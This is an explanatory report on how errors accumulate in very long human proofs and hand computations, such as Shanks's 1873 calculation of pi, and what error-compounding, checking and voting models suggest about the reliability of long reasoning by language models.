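# Error rates in very long human proofs and computations, and what they suggest about long machine reasoning

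## Long chains of steps, errors and checks: the background

Mathematicians have published proofs that run to thousands of pages, and before electronic computers, people spent years, sometimes decades, on a single calculation by hand. Such work consists of very many small steps, most of which rely on earlier ones, so an early mistake can ruin what follows. William Shanks's hand computation of pi, published in 1873, went wrong partway through, and nobody noticed for about seventy years. Since then, other people and more recently computers have redone a good deal of this old work, and language models have begun to produce chains of reasoning of comparable length. There is now some evidence on the old question of whether a person or a machine can be trusted to carry out a very long chain of dependent steps without an outside check.

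David Hume gave an early statement of the problem in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that the rules of arithmetic are infallible but the people who apply them are not, so even a proof warrants only a degree of confidence. He argued that any long sum can be reduced to additions of two numbers at a time. If any one of these additions were perfectly certain, all of them would be, and so would the total. But nobody thinks the total of a merchant's long account is perfectly certain, so the small additions cannot be either. In modern terms, if each of N steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − ε)^N, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out.

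### Steps, slips, gaps and false results

In this report, a step is one small operation in a proof or a computation, such as an inference, an operation on a digit, or an entry in a table. In the sum 47 + 38, adding 7 and 8, writing down 5 and carrying 1 is a step. The next column needs the carried 1, so the two columns form a very short serial chain, a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Proofs have the same structure, at least in principle. *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (Nathanson, 2008) describes each line of a proof as a simple consequence of earlier lines or of theorems already proved.

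A long computation is a serial chain only if its steps depend on earlier ones. A mistake in a running total over ten thousand items carries through to the end, whereas a mistake in one of ten thousand table entries, each computed from scratch, does not affect the others.

A slip is a local mistake in a step that the worker understood correctly, such as a wrong digit or a wrong sign. In the example above, forgetting the carried 1 gives 75 instead of 85. A single sign error also led the AI company OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts on 7 October 2026, a day after it had published 722 of them, largely the work of an unreleased model. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)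 explains that the two related papers used a construction that the wrong sign had broken.

A gap is a missing or unjustified step in a proof whose conclusion may still be true. Nathanson's example is the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which shows how to build an equilateral triangle on a given line segment. Euclid draws a circle centered on each end of the segment and takes a point where the circles cross. They do cross, but his axioms don't guarantee it.

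Gaps are harder to identify than slips because mathematicians leave out routine steps on purpose. A proof with every detail written in would be unreadable, but some readers cannot follow a step that others find obvious. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and about a hundred referee reports. One referee objected to a proof in the first round, then wrote in the second that he was not sure why. An editor called the gap the natural type of mistake, a spot where the argument gets from one line to the next by a miracle.

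A false result is a published theorem or number that is itself wrong. In the seventeenth century, Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1903, Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, which anyone can confirm by multiplying.

A theorem can be true even if its published proof is wrong, and people who count errors easily confuse wrong proofs with false theorems. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof was wrong, but the theorem is true, and others later proved it by different means. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to David Hilbert's twenty-first problem, and he still believed it when he died in 1967. The theorem he claimed was false, as Andrei Bolibruch showed with a counterexample in 1989. Work that relied on Kempe's theorem would have needed only a new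 reference, whereas work that relied on Plemelj's had a gap in its argument. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) withdrew a statement he had made in several talks, that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by a self-described non-mathematician, collects dozens of such stories and concludes that faulty proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims. In one story, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting Hilbert's papers when German publishers prepared his collected works, and by Gian-Carlo Rota's account she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. The essay admits that this evidence is anecdotal, but the anecdotes probably undercount faulty proofs of true theorems, which would strengthen its conclusion. Counterexamples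 eventually expose false theorems but can't expose a faulty proof of a true one, so people should be more likely to miss the faulty proofs.

In a serial calculation, one wrong digit in the middle almost always makes the final number wrong, since a second error would have to cancel the first exactly.

### Referees, repetition and proof assistants

When a mathematician submits a paper, the journal's editor asks a referee, another mathematician who knows the area, to judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. Usually only one referee checks correctness. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average effort at eight to ten hours, though fifty was not unusual for some of them. Most did not read line by line but looked for the few places where the proof had to do something new. One said he would open a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, because he had worked on the problem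 and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believed the rest because it was plausible. Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they find a step they cannot follow, and the author tries to supply the missing argument. Nathanson is harsher and thinks that referees only glance at the proofs in most papers in most refereed journals, but he gives no count. The referee is an independent check to the extent that his errors are not tied to the author's, but he may still share the author's idea of what is obvious.

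Repeating a computation and comparing the answers exposes random mistakes very well, since two unrelated slips would have to produce the same wrong digit to go unnoticed. For example, a computer took 77 hours and 64 gigabytes of memory to calculate the character table of E8, a huge table that describes one of the most complicated symmetry structures in mathematics. Stray radiation can flip a bit in memory, and Thomas Hales, quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, estimated how often by assuming 1,000 failures per billion hours for each megabit. Sixty-four gigabytes is about 524,000 megabits, so the run should have had about 40 failures. People have since repeated the calculation about five times with identical results, so it is very unlikely that a random fault spoiled the table.

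Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence against a common-cause error, one that the producer and the checker share because they copied from each other, reasoned alike or used the same source. Five runs of one faulty program agree, as do two clerks who start from the same wrong formula. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled a colleague asking him to check a wartime calculation of the chance that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic was apparently correct but that he did not know about the formulas for the nuclear data, and the colleague replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Self-checks, where people go over their own work, are the most exposed to shared error. The mathematician Vaughan Jones observed that while debugging a program one becomes wrongly convinced at least twenty times that it is correct.

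A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs in a formal language so that a computer can verify every inference. The best known are Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, and rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalization. The check follows a fixed procedure and needs no judgement. A small program in the software, called the kernel, decides whether a proof passes. *What is the kernel?*, from a technical guide to Lean, explains why its designers keep it small. Lean's users want search procedures, shortcuts and a convenient editor, and the code for all of these may contain bugs. But these tools must give the kernel a complete proof in a minimal language, and the kernel checks it from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that the tools' code therefore doesn't need to be trusted. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own and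 use it to recheck exported proofs, which guards against a bug in the official one.

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file. No kernel can detect a misstated theorem, which is a formal statement that has a correct proof but does not mean what the human theorem means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists human error in the statement among the risks that remain even after its strictest procedure.

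### Reasoning by language models

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The software appends that token to the text and runs the prediction again. When a model "reasons", it produces a long stretch of intermediate text this way before it gives an answer. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict each step from correct earlier steps must, in use, predict each step from its own earlier predictions, which may be wrong. A clerk who carries a wrong subtotal to the next page likewise bases later sums on an error.

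Some machine proofs now invite comparison with human work because of their length. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with another 17 hours for formalization and verification, Mint reports. In October 2026 the company announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but did not publish it. Five physicists on a committee want to convince themselves that it is correct before releasing it, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release of 722 manuscripts came with a Lean formalization, by the count in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so readers have little more than the text for checking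 the rest.

The analogy between a model and a human calculator needs testing. A model doesn't spend months on a calculation, getting tired and bored as a person would. Two copies of one model also share all their habits, unlike two human calculators, so common-cause errors should be more likely. The models' error patterns may also differ from the simple formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with one right answer. Their output was almost perfect at short lengths, but accuracy collapsed around a characteristic length, more steeply than independent errors would produce, so earlier steps were affecting the error rate of later ones. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), by contrast, ran sixteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on chains of up to 128 steps, and most stayed at or near perfect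 accuracy, although one small reasoning model fell to 70%. These chains are short compared with any of the proofs above.

### Three versions of the claim

"Long reasoning needs checking" can mean at least three things, and the evidence may support one without supporting the others.

1. The redundancy claim: a long chain needs some redundancy, if only a self-check.
2. The independence claim: a long chain needs an independent check, by someone or something whose errors are not tied to the producer's.
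3. The mechanical claim: at great length only a mechanical check is enough.

Hume described rough versions of all three. He wrote that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he runs over his proofs, and grows more when his friends approve. Merchants, he added, trust the "artificial structure" of the accounts rather than the accountant's skill. He presumably meant the double-entry method, in which every sum appears twice and the two sides must balance. The same clerk can carry out this mechanical check, so a mechanical check is not necessarily independent.

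A counterexample to the redundancy claim would be a long chain that came out right although its producer never rechecked any of it. Someone else must have verified it afterwards, or nobody would know it was right. Evidence against the independence claim would be results that only their producers had checked and that later held up when other people redid them. The mechanical claim would be weakened if computer formalization of very long proofs that only humans had read kept finding no serious errors.

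Hume also raises the worry that no check could ever be enough. A check is itself fallible reasoning, so it needs its own check, and so on without end, until, he argues, no confidence remains. Millican replies in *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that reason does not oblige anyone to keep checking. That seems right for practical purposes, since a fallible second calculation can still remove most of the errors in the first, and we can measure how many it removes.

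### Errors that nobody found

Counts of historical errors include only the errors that somebody found. Maurice Lecat's 1935 list contains 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but it gives little indication of how many he missed. Greiffenhagen's interviewees told him that mistakes usually come to light when someone tries to use a result, and that a mistake in a paper nobody studies may stay there. They also thought serious mistakes were rare. Greiffenhagen sees some support for this in the fact that people tell stories about the ones that do occur, but they can only tell stories about mistakes that have been discovered. Zeilberger (2008), in *If You Want Mathematical Truth, You Better Pay For It!*, agreed with Nathanson that there must be many undetected errors, since most referees are not thorough.

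A small trial suggests that errors in published mathematics are not hard to find. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he checked each one himself and confirmed all five. One of his examples is a 2023 paper of his own. He chose the sample himself. He does not claim that the other papers are free of errors, so five is a minimum. He adds that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, and that specialists pass on the corrections as folklore.

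The same bias distorts comparisons. A famous proof with hundreds of careful readers will have a longer list of known errors than an obscure one of equal quality. When researchers test a language model, they normally know the right answer to every problem, so they can count every wrong answer. For human proofs and computations, they can count only the errors that later readers happened to catch. Comparing the two error rates directly therefore makes humans look more accurate than they are, by an unknown amount.

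## What theory says about errors in long chains

Hume's worry about long sums can be expressed as a formula. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the chance that the whole chain has no errors is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to e^(−pn), because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The average number of errors in a chain is pn. When pn is 1, about 37% of chains have no errors, and when pn is 10, about one in 22,000 has none.

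The chance of completing n steps without error, e^(−pn), falls to one half at n = ln 2 / p, or about 0.693/p, where p is the error rate per step. A clerk who makes one mistake in 10,000 digit operations therefore has even odds of an error-free run at about 6,900 operations. To have even odds over a million operations, the clerk would need an error rate near 7 in 10 million, about 144 times lower. Halving the error rate only doubles the length, so slightly more care isn't enough to get from thousands of steps to millions.

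The formula ignores the possibility that errors cancel. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out a simple case, a memory element that holds a yes or a no and flips by mistake with a fixed probability in each cycle. A second flip restores the right value. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the element holds the right value in 57% of runs after 10,000 cycles, although only 37% of runs have had no flip. With more cycles, the share of runs with the right value falls towards 50%, the same as a coin toss.

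### Checks and shared mistakes

A check that catches a fraction d of the errors, with a correct repair each time, lowers the error rate from p to p(1 − d). If our clerk has a check that catches 90% of his slips, his rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and he has even odds of completing about 69,000 operations without an error. To have even odds over a million operations, he needs a check that catches 99.3%. Two 90% checks would leave 1% of the errors, which is almost enough, but only if the second checker's oversights are unrelated to the first's, since the second check adds nothing if both overlook the same errors.

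Suppose two clerks carry out the same digit operations, make errors independently, and compare every result. If each clerk errs with probability p per step, the chance that both write the same wrong digit at a given step is about p²/9, since there are nine possible wrong digits. For p = 1 in 10,000, this is roughly 1 in 900 million. Over a million steps, there is about a 0.1% chance that any error gets through.

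Suppose that a small share of each clerk's errors are common-cause errors, for example because both look up values in the same misprinted table. The comparison never finds these. The table below shows how quickly they become most of the undetected errors as their share grows, for two clerks with p = 1 in 10,000 who compare each of a million steps.

| Share of errors that are common-cause | Expected shared errors | Expected coincidences | Chance that some error survives |
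|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.001 | over 99.9% |

If 1% of errors have a common cause, those errors outnumber coincidences by about 900 to 1, and the comparison is in effect a check with d = 0.99. If both clerks become ten times more careful, coincidences fall a hundredfold but shared errors fall only tenfold. A third clerk using the same misprinted table wouldn't catch the errors it causes. Coincidences would matter more only if the common-cause share were below about 1 in 90,000. It seems unwise to assume a share that small without evidence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, even programmers who worked separately from one specification produced programs that failed together more often than independence predicts.

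### Checking in segments

A worker who checks only at the end may have to redo a great deal of work. Suppose a chain has 100,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake. If the final check gives only a pass or a fail, the worker needs about 22,000 attempts on average, or more than two billion steps. If the check also locates the first mistake, the worker can resume from there. Each mistake still spoils everything after it, so the total is about 600,000 steps on average. Checking every 500 steps reduces the total to about 110,000, including the work of checking.

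The figure of 500 comes from a formula that engineers use on supercomputers. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, calculate that a machine with 100,000 processors, each of which fails once a century, has a failure about every nine hours. Engineers therefore have long programs save their state at intervals, so that a failure loses only the work since the last save. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the best interval by balancing the time spent saving against the work lost to failures.

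Suppose a segment has L steps, each step has error probability p, and checking the segment and saving the result takes as much work as c steps. The checks add c/L to the work per useful step. A segment contains an error with probability of about pL, and the worker then repeats all L steps, which adds about pL per useful step. The total overhead, about c/L + pL, is smallest when the two terms are equal, at L = √(c/p), where it is about 2√(cp). With c = 25 and p = 1 in 10,000, L is 500 steps. The checks and the repeated work each add about 5%, so the overhead is about 10%. This percentage doesn't depend on the length of the job, so the total work grows only in proportion to that length.

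The survey gives a slightly different formula, √(2c/p), for crashes, because an operator notices a crash at once and loses half a segment of work on average. A silent error, which produces a wrong value without stopping the program, stays hidden until the next check, so the operator loses the whole segment.

A program must check its results before saving them. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, point out that it may otherwise save a corrupted state, and when the error comes to light, nobody knows which saved state is the last good one. Keeping several old states helps, but the error may be older than all of them, and then the work has to start again from the beginning. They also corrected a formula published by Lu, Zheng and Chien, under which slower error detection called for longer segments between saves. Slower detection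 adds time for every error, but the added time doesn't depend on segment length, so the best length stays the same.

Segment checking saves rework, but it can't remove errors that the check misses. With p = 1 in 10,000 and a check that catches 99%, a million-step job still ends with one undetected error on average, however short the segments are. According to Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, imperfect checks are still worth having, although they work best when unevenly spaced. If checks take so long, or errors are so frequent, that the best segment would be shorter than the check itself, they recommend doing part of the work more than once. In the simple model, the best segment is shorter than the check when c exceeds 1/p.

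### Majority voting

If a worker does each step three times, they can keep the answer that at least two copies agree on. If each copy is independently wrong with probability p, the vote can fail only when two or more are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 3 in 100 million, so a million steps have about a 3% chance of any failure. Each further pair of copies cuts the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) states the general result that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

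For a 90% chance that all n steps are right, each step can fail with probability at most about 0.1/n. If the failure rate shrinks exponentially with the number of copies, the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Even for a worker who gets one step in ten wrong, the chance that most of r copies are wrong is at most 0.6^r, by a standard bound, so 33 copies are enough for a million steps and 47 for a billion.

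*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a rule that takes less computation. The system keeps asking a language model for answers to one small step until one answer leads by a set number of votes. A run using this rule completed a million steps without an error. For a model that is wrong one time in ten, a lead of eight votes is enough for a million steps and takes about ten answers per step. A billion steps need a lead of eleven votes and about fourteen answers per step.

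*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system, lists three assumptions behind such schemes: errors in different runs of the model are independent, the error rate is below one half, and wrong answers usually differ from each other. It supports the last assumption with earlier observations that models make varied mistakes on small tasks. For independence, it relies on giving each run a different random seed. But a different seed can't correct an error that the model makes in every run. If 1% of the poor worker's errors are shared by all copies, each step fails one time in a thousand no matter how many copies vote, and the chain has about a 50% chance of having failed after 700 steps.

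The size of the shared part probably depends on the task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which make every attempt fail in the same way. Voting helps only with the slips. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative test to tell slips from gaps in advance, and infer the type of error from whether voting helped.

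*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also finds that a deep chain of agents can keep its error near zero with enough cross-checking. Its model covers only erasures, which in coding theory means information that goes missing in a known place. It doesn't cover debates between models because, as the paper notes, a debater may be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

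In all of these calculations, the person or program that counts the votes never makes a mistake. Von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 Caltech lectures, published in 1956, and asked whether a machine can compute reliably if every part, including those that do the checking, sometimes fails.

One of von Neumann's basic parts is the majority organ, which takes three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. If it fails with probability ε and each input is wrong with probability at most η, then in general we can only say that the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, which is larger than η. The bound grows at every stage, and von Neumann concluded that in a machine with many stages in series it would be "impractical or impossible to obtain any kind of accuracy". If the three inputs are independent copies of the same signal, the bound improves to ε + 3η²,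 which can be smaller than η, so the organs can correct some errors as fast as they occur.

Repeated voting can control errors only if each part's failure rate, ε, is below 1/6. The error rate then settles at about ε + 3ε², so parts that fail 8% of the time give signals that are wrong about 10% of the time. At 1/6 or above, the error rate drifts to one half. The construction that von Neumann could prove for any network needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it tripled the number of parts for each extra step of depth. A network 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

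He then described a scheme that needs fewer parts, which he named multiplexing. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle are live, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are live, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra components shuffle and combine the wires to bring the bundle back towards agreement. This works if the parts fail less than 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7% of operations and a bundle of 10,000 in about 2 in 10 billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors, and a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He surmised, without a proof, that the bundle size need only grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

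Michael Godfrey, who prepared a corrected edition of the lectures in 2010, noted errors in the figures of the 1956 printing that weren't in the original typescript. One of von Neumann's formulas for the malfunction rate is also wrong and doesn't match his own table. The recalculated rates are up to about five times higher, which makes little difference when the rates fall by a factor of millions.

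The 14,000 wires are needed because the checking parts fail as often as the working parts. By the bound used above, 17 copies of each operation would be enough for the same computer if the vote counter were perfect. A small component that almost never fails, like the kernel of a proof assistant, can therefore save a great deal of repetition.

Later work has found more precise noise limits for particular kinds of machine. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, studied formulas, which are circuits that use each component's output only once. When the components have two inputs, reliable computation is possible if they fail at a rate below a threshold of about 8.9%, and Unger proved that it is impossible at the threshold itself. Gács (1986) states that reliable computation with unreliable parts needs massive parallelism, because stored information decays unless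 something maintains it.

Von Neumann had the brain in mind, since animals carry out long chains of operations with noisy cells. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his answer because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. A careful clerk's error rate is far below any of these noise limits, so for human chains the harder condition to meet is that errors be independent. Von Neumann warned that without the random shuffling, a machine can store its mistakes and perpetuate them. He also called his own assumption of a constant error rate, unaffected by time or earlier inputs, "unrealistic".

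### How the assumptions fail

Error rates vary between workers and over time, and this variation alone changes the chance of a clean run. If half of a group of clerks never err and the other half err twice in 10,000 steps, the average is still 1 in 10,000. But over 100,000 steps, half of the runs are clean, while the formula gives 0.005%. An average error rate from short tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often long runs succeed. If the rates don't rise with length, using the average can only understate the chance of a clean run.

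Errors may also cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a simple model in which each error raises the failure rate at later steps, so that the average rate grows by a constant factor per step. If the rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows 0.1% per step, the expected number of errors after 5,000 steps is about 15, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent. The chance of a run with no errors is still 61%, because the rate does not rise until an error occurs. The errors are concentrated in a minority of very bad runs. The paper offers the model as a qualitative intuition and does not fit it to data.

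Many errors are repairable. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling a chain as either on track or off track, with probability p of going off track at each step and probability r of getting back on. After a long time, the chance of being on track is r/(p + r). With p = 1 in 10,000 and r = 1 in 100, a chain that starts on track stays above 99% at any length. Von Neumann's memory element is the special case where r equals p, so its chance of being on track approaches 50%. The model fits a worker who notices a wrong turn and goes back to it, but not a running total that nobody rechecks, where r is practically zero.

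A later contradiction can expose an earlier mistake, for example when two routes to the same quantity disagree. Benoit and colleagues describe the same delay in computers, where a corrupted value is detected only when the program uses it. Suppose each step has a p = 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a mistake, and each later step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it. A long finished chain then contains about 0.1 undiscovered errors on average, probably all made near the end. But if one error in twenty never leads to a contradiction, a million-step chain will contain about five such errors, and its consistency is no evidence against them.

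Finally, some answers are easy to verify however long they took to find. For example, it doesn't matter how many slips Cole made while searching for the factors of 2^67 − 1. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the worker needs about a thousand attempts, and a reliable check will recognize the good one. Benoit and colleagues describe a program that solves large systems of equations by repeated approximation. It can test whether two vectors are perpendicular and recompute how far its current answer is from a solution, using little computation compared with one round of the approximation. Formal proofs are likewise easy for a kernel to check, however long they took to find.

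Many long calculations have no such complete shortcut. A clerk can check a long sum by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of the entries and the digits of the total, then checking that both results leave the same remainder when divided by nine. A random wrong total passes this test about one time in nine, and a total with two digits swapped always passes. To be more certain, the clerk generally has to add the column again.

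### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the compounding formula to argue that today's language models, which he calls autoregressive because they produce text token by token, have no future. He supposes that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes 67 slides in which he concluded that such models can't be made factual or controllable. Miranda traces the most cited version of the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun and calculates that half of all outputs would be wrong after about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and after about 700 at 0.1%.

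Miranda notes that the algebra is correct and lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself, with its training pulling it back towards the truth.

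What counts as an error also matters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which calls the problem snowballing errors, states it formally for a task with a single correct response, where any departure from that response is fatal. A proof can be worded correctly in countless ways, so e should include only the tokens that spoil the argument, not those that are merely unexpected. Multiplication allows much less freedom, so the formula should fit it better.

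Arbuzov and colleagues base their reply on this difference between tokens. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, reliability falls much more slowly than LeCun predicts, and if the number stops growing, reliability stays constant. But if key tokens make up 9% of the text at all lengths, the decay is still exponential, with a half-clean length about eleven times longer. Their case against exponential decay depends on the hypothesis that even a book-length argument rests on a bounded number of critical decisions. That may be true of an essay, but it can't be true of a long hand calculation, where almost every digit matters. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their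 model together on one benchmark.

They also argue that errors cluster. After a mistake on a key token, the later tokens agree with it, and the result is fluent but wrong. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that this can happen because a model has no memory of what it meant apart from the text. For a given average error rate, clustering raises the share of error-free runs, but it also makes self-correction harder because the later text supports the mistake.

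In a debate that The Decoder reported, the physicist Adam Brown answered LeCun by pointing out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This counts against any claim that the models break down after a few hundred tokens, but it doesn't show whether their error rate is tiny or they repair their mistakes along the way.

Miranda proposes measuring how often a system succeeds at different lengths, with and without a strict verifier such as Lean, to see whether the independent formula or the two-state model with recovery fits better. He reports no results. If Lean rejects a faulty stretch and the model tries again, the errors that Lean can detect no longer accumulate, and the amount of computation can be calculated as it is for segment checking. LeCun's exponent then applies only to the length of one segment and to errors that Lean cannot detect.

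## Long hand computations that were later redone by machine

The calculations above assumed that a clerk makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, an illustrative figure. We can estimate the real rate for a few people who calculated by hand, because others later redid their work and compared the results. The best documented is William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in Houghton-le-Spring, in north-east England, and calculated pi in his spare time.

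### Shanks and the 528th digit

Shanks used a formula that John Machin discovered in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

For small x, arctan x equals the infinite series x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …. Shanks therefore had to calculate the odd powers of 1/5 and 1/239, divide each by its exponent, and add the results with alternating signs. Each power is calculated from the one before it, so an error in one carries into all the later ones, but a digit miscopied into one term during the addition does not affect the other terms.

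William Shanks published his digits of pi in three stages, which Brian Hayes reconstructs in "Pencil, Paper, and Pi" (*American Scientist*, 2014). In January 1853 an article gave 530 decimal places, of which his old schoolmaster, William Rutherford, had confirmed 440. That spring Shanks reached 607 places for a small book, and in 1873, after leaving pi alone for twenty years, he extended his figures to 707. An independent calculation confirmed the first 500 places in 1854, and nobody seems to have checked the rest until the 1940s.

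In 1944 D. F. Ferguson, who taught at the Royal Naval College in Dartmouth, began to calculate pi from a different formula:

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

Ferguson's digits differed from Shanks's at the 528th decimal place. He rechecked his work and the digits still disagreed, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shanks, William* (2008). In December 1945 the editor of a journal of mathematical tables suggested that John Wrench recalculate pi by Machin's formula. Wrench collaborated with Levi Smith, who had been working on the arctan(1/239) series since 1940, and their digits agreed with Ferguson's. The three published their results jointly in *A New Approximation to π* (1947).

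Ferguson traced the error to the term 1/(497 × 5^497) in the series for arctan(1/5). From the 528th place on, the term's digits are 0080482897, but Shanks wrote 008482897, omitting the zero in the 531st place. This moved every later digit one place to the left and made the term too large by about 4.3 units in the 531st place. Machin's formula multiplies arctan(1/5) by 16, so pi came out too large by about 7 units in the 530th place, which changed the digits in places 528 to 530 from 494 to 501.

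Hayes explains that the digits of this term repeat every 210 places, so Shanks could extend it without arithmetic by copying a stretch from earlier in the same number. The lost zero was the first digit beyond the 530 places he already had.

Hayes reproduced Shanks's number as far as the 601st place by dropping five digits from another term, 1/(145 × 5^145), at the 569th place and closing up the rest. Ferguson had thought that Shanks left out every digit of this term from the 569th place on, but Hayes tried that and did not get Shanks's number. The digits of this term also repeat, every 28 places, so Shanks may have lost the five digits in copying again. Biographies, including MacTutor's *William Shanks*, are therefore not quite right in saying that he omitted two terms.

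Wrench and Smith found three more errors. The sum for arctan(1/5) was off by one unit in the 533rd place and wrong again near the 602nd, and the sum for arctan(1/239) was wrong from about the 592nd. In Hayes's reconstruction, a 2 became a 3 shortly after the lost zero, which is probably the one-unit error. He found no simple slip that explains the other two.

### How accurate was he?

Hayes counts 506 terms in the arctan(1/5) series, each carried to 709 places. The arctan(1/239) series needed only about 150 terms, because they shrink much faster. On average about half the places in a term are leading zeros, which leaves about 230,000 digits to work out, copy and add. If each digit took four or five operations, the whole job took about a million. Five known errors remained after whatever checking Shanks did, a rate of 1 in 200,000 operations. At this rate the chance of finishing without an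 error is less than 1%, and he would have needed to be about seven times more accurate to have even odds.

The average hides a very uneven record, as the approximate number of new digits at each stage shows.

| Stage | Places of pi | New digits in the terms | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1853 | 530 | 130,000 | 0 |
| Spring 1853 | 607 | 40,000 | 5 |
| 1873 | 707 | 60,000 | unknown |

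The last entry is unknown because the unexplained errors before the 607th place would hide any later ones. If the five errors had fallen at random among the digits of 1853, the chance of all of them landing in the spring extension would have been about one in a thousand, so something probably changed that spring. Hayes wonders whether Shanks was hurrying to get his book to its subscribers or, at 41, was beginning to lose his close vision. Rutherford's help may also explain some of the difference, since a disagreement between the two men's results would have exposed errors in the first 440 places. But Shanks alone checked the next 90 places, and they were also correct apart from misprints and the rounding of the last two digits.

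An earlier calculation fits Shanks's average error rate. In 1721 an anonymous calculator in Philadelphia worked out pi to 154 places from 314 terms of a slower series. The result was right to the 152nd place, and nobody is known to have done better until 1844. The calculation took roughly 24,000 digits of terms, about a tenth of Shanks's total, so at his average rate we would expect half an error.

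### Why his checking missed it

According to MacTutor, Shanks would calculate new digits all morning and spend the afternoon checking them. Neither Hayes nor the Dictionary of Scientific Biography mentions this habit, and nobody knows what the checking consisted of. Repeating the divisions would have caught wrong quotients, but he made the fatal slip in a line that needed no division. Adding the columns again would have caught a wrong carry, but a column with a miscopied term gives the same wrong total every time. He could only have found the slip by comparing the copied line with its source or by multiplying it back.

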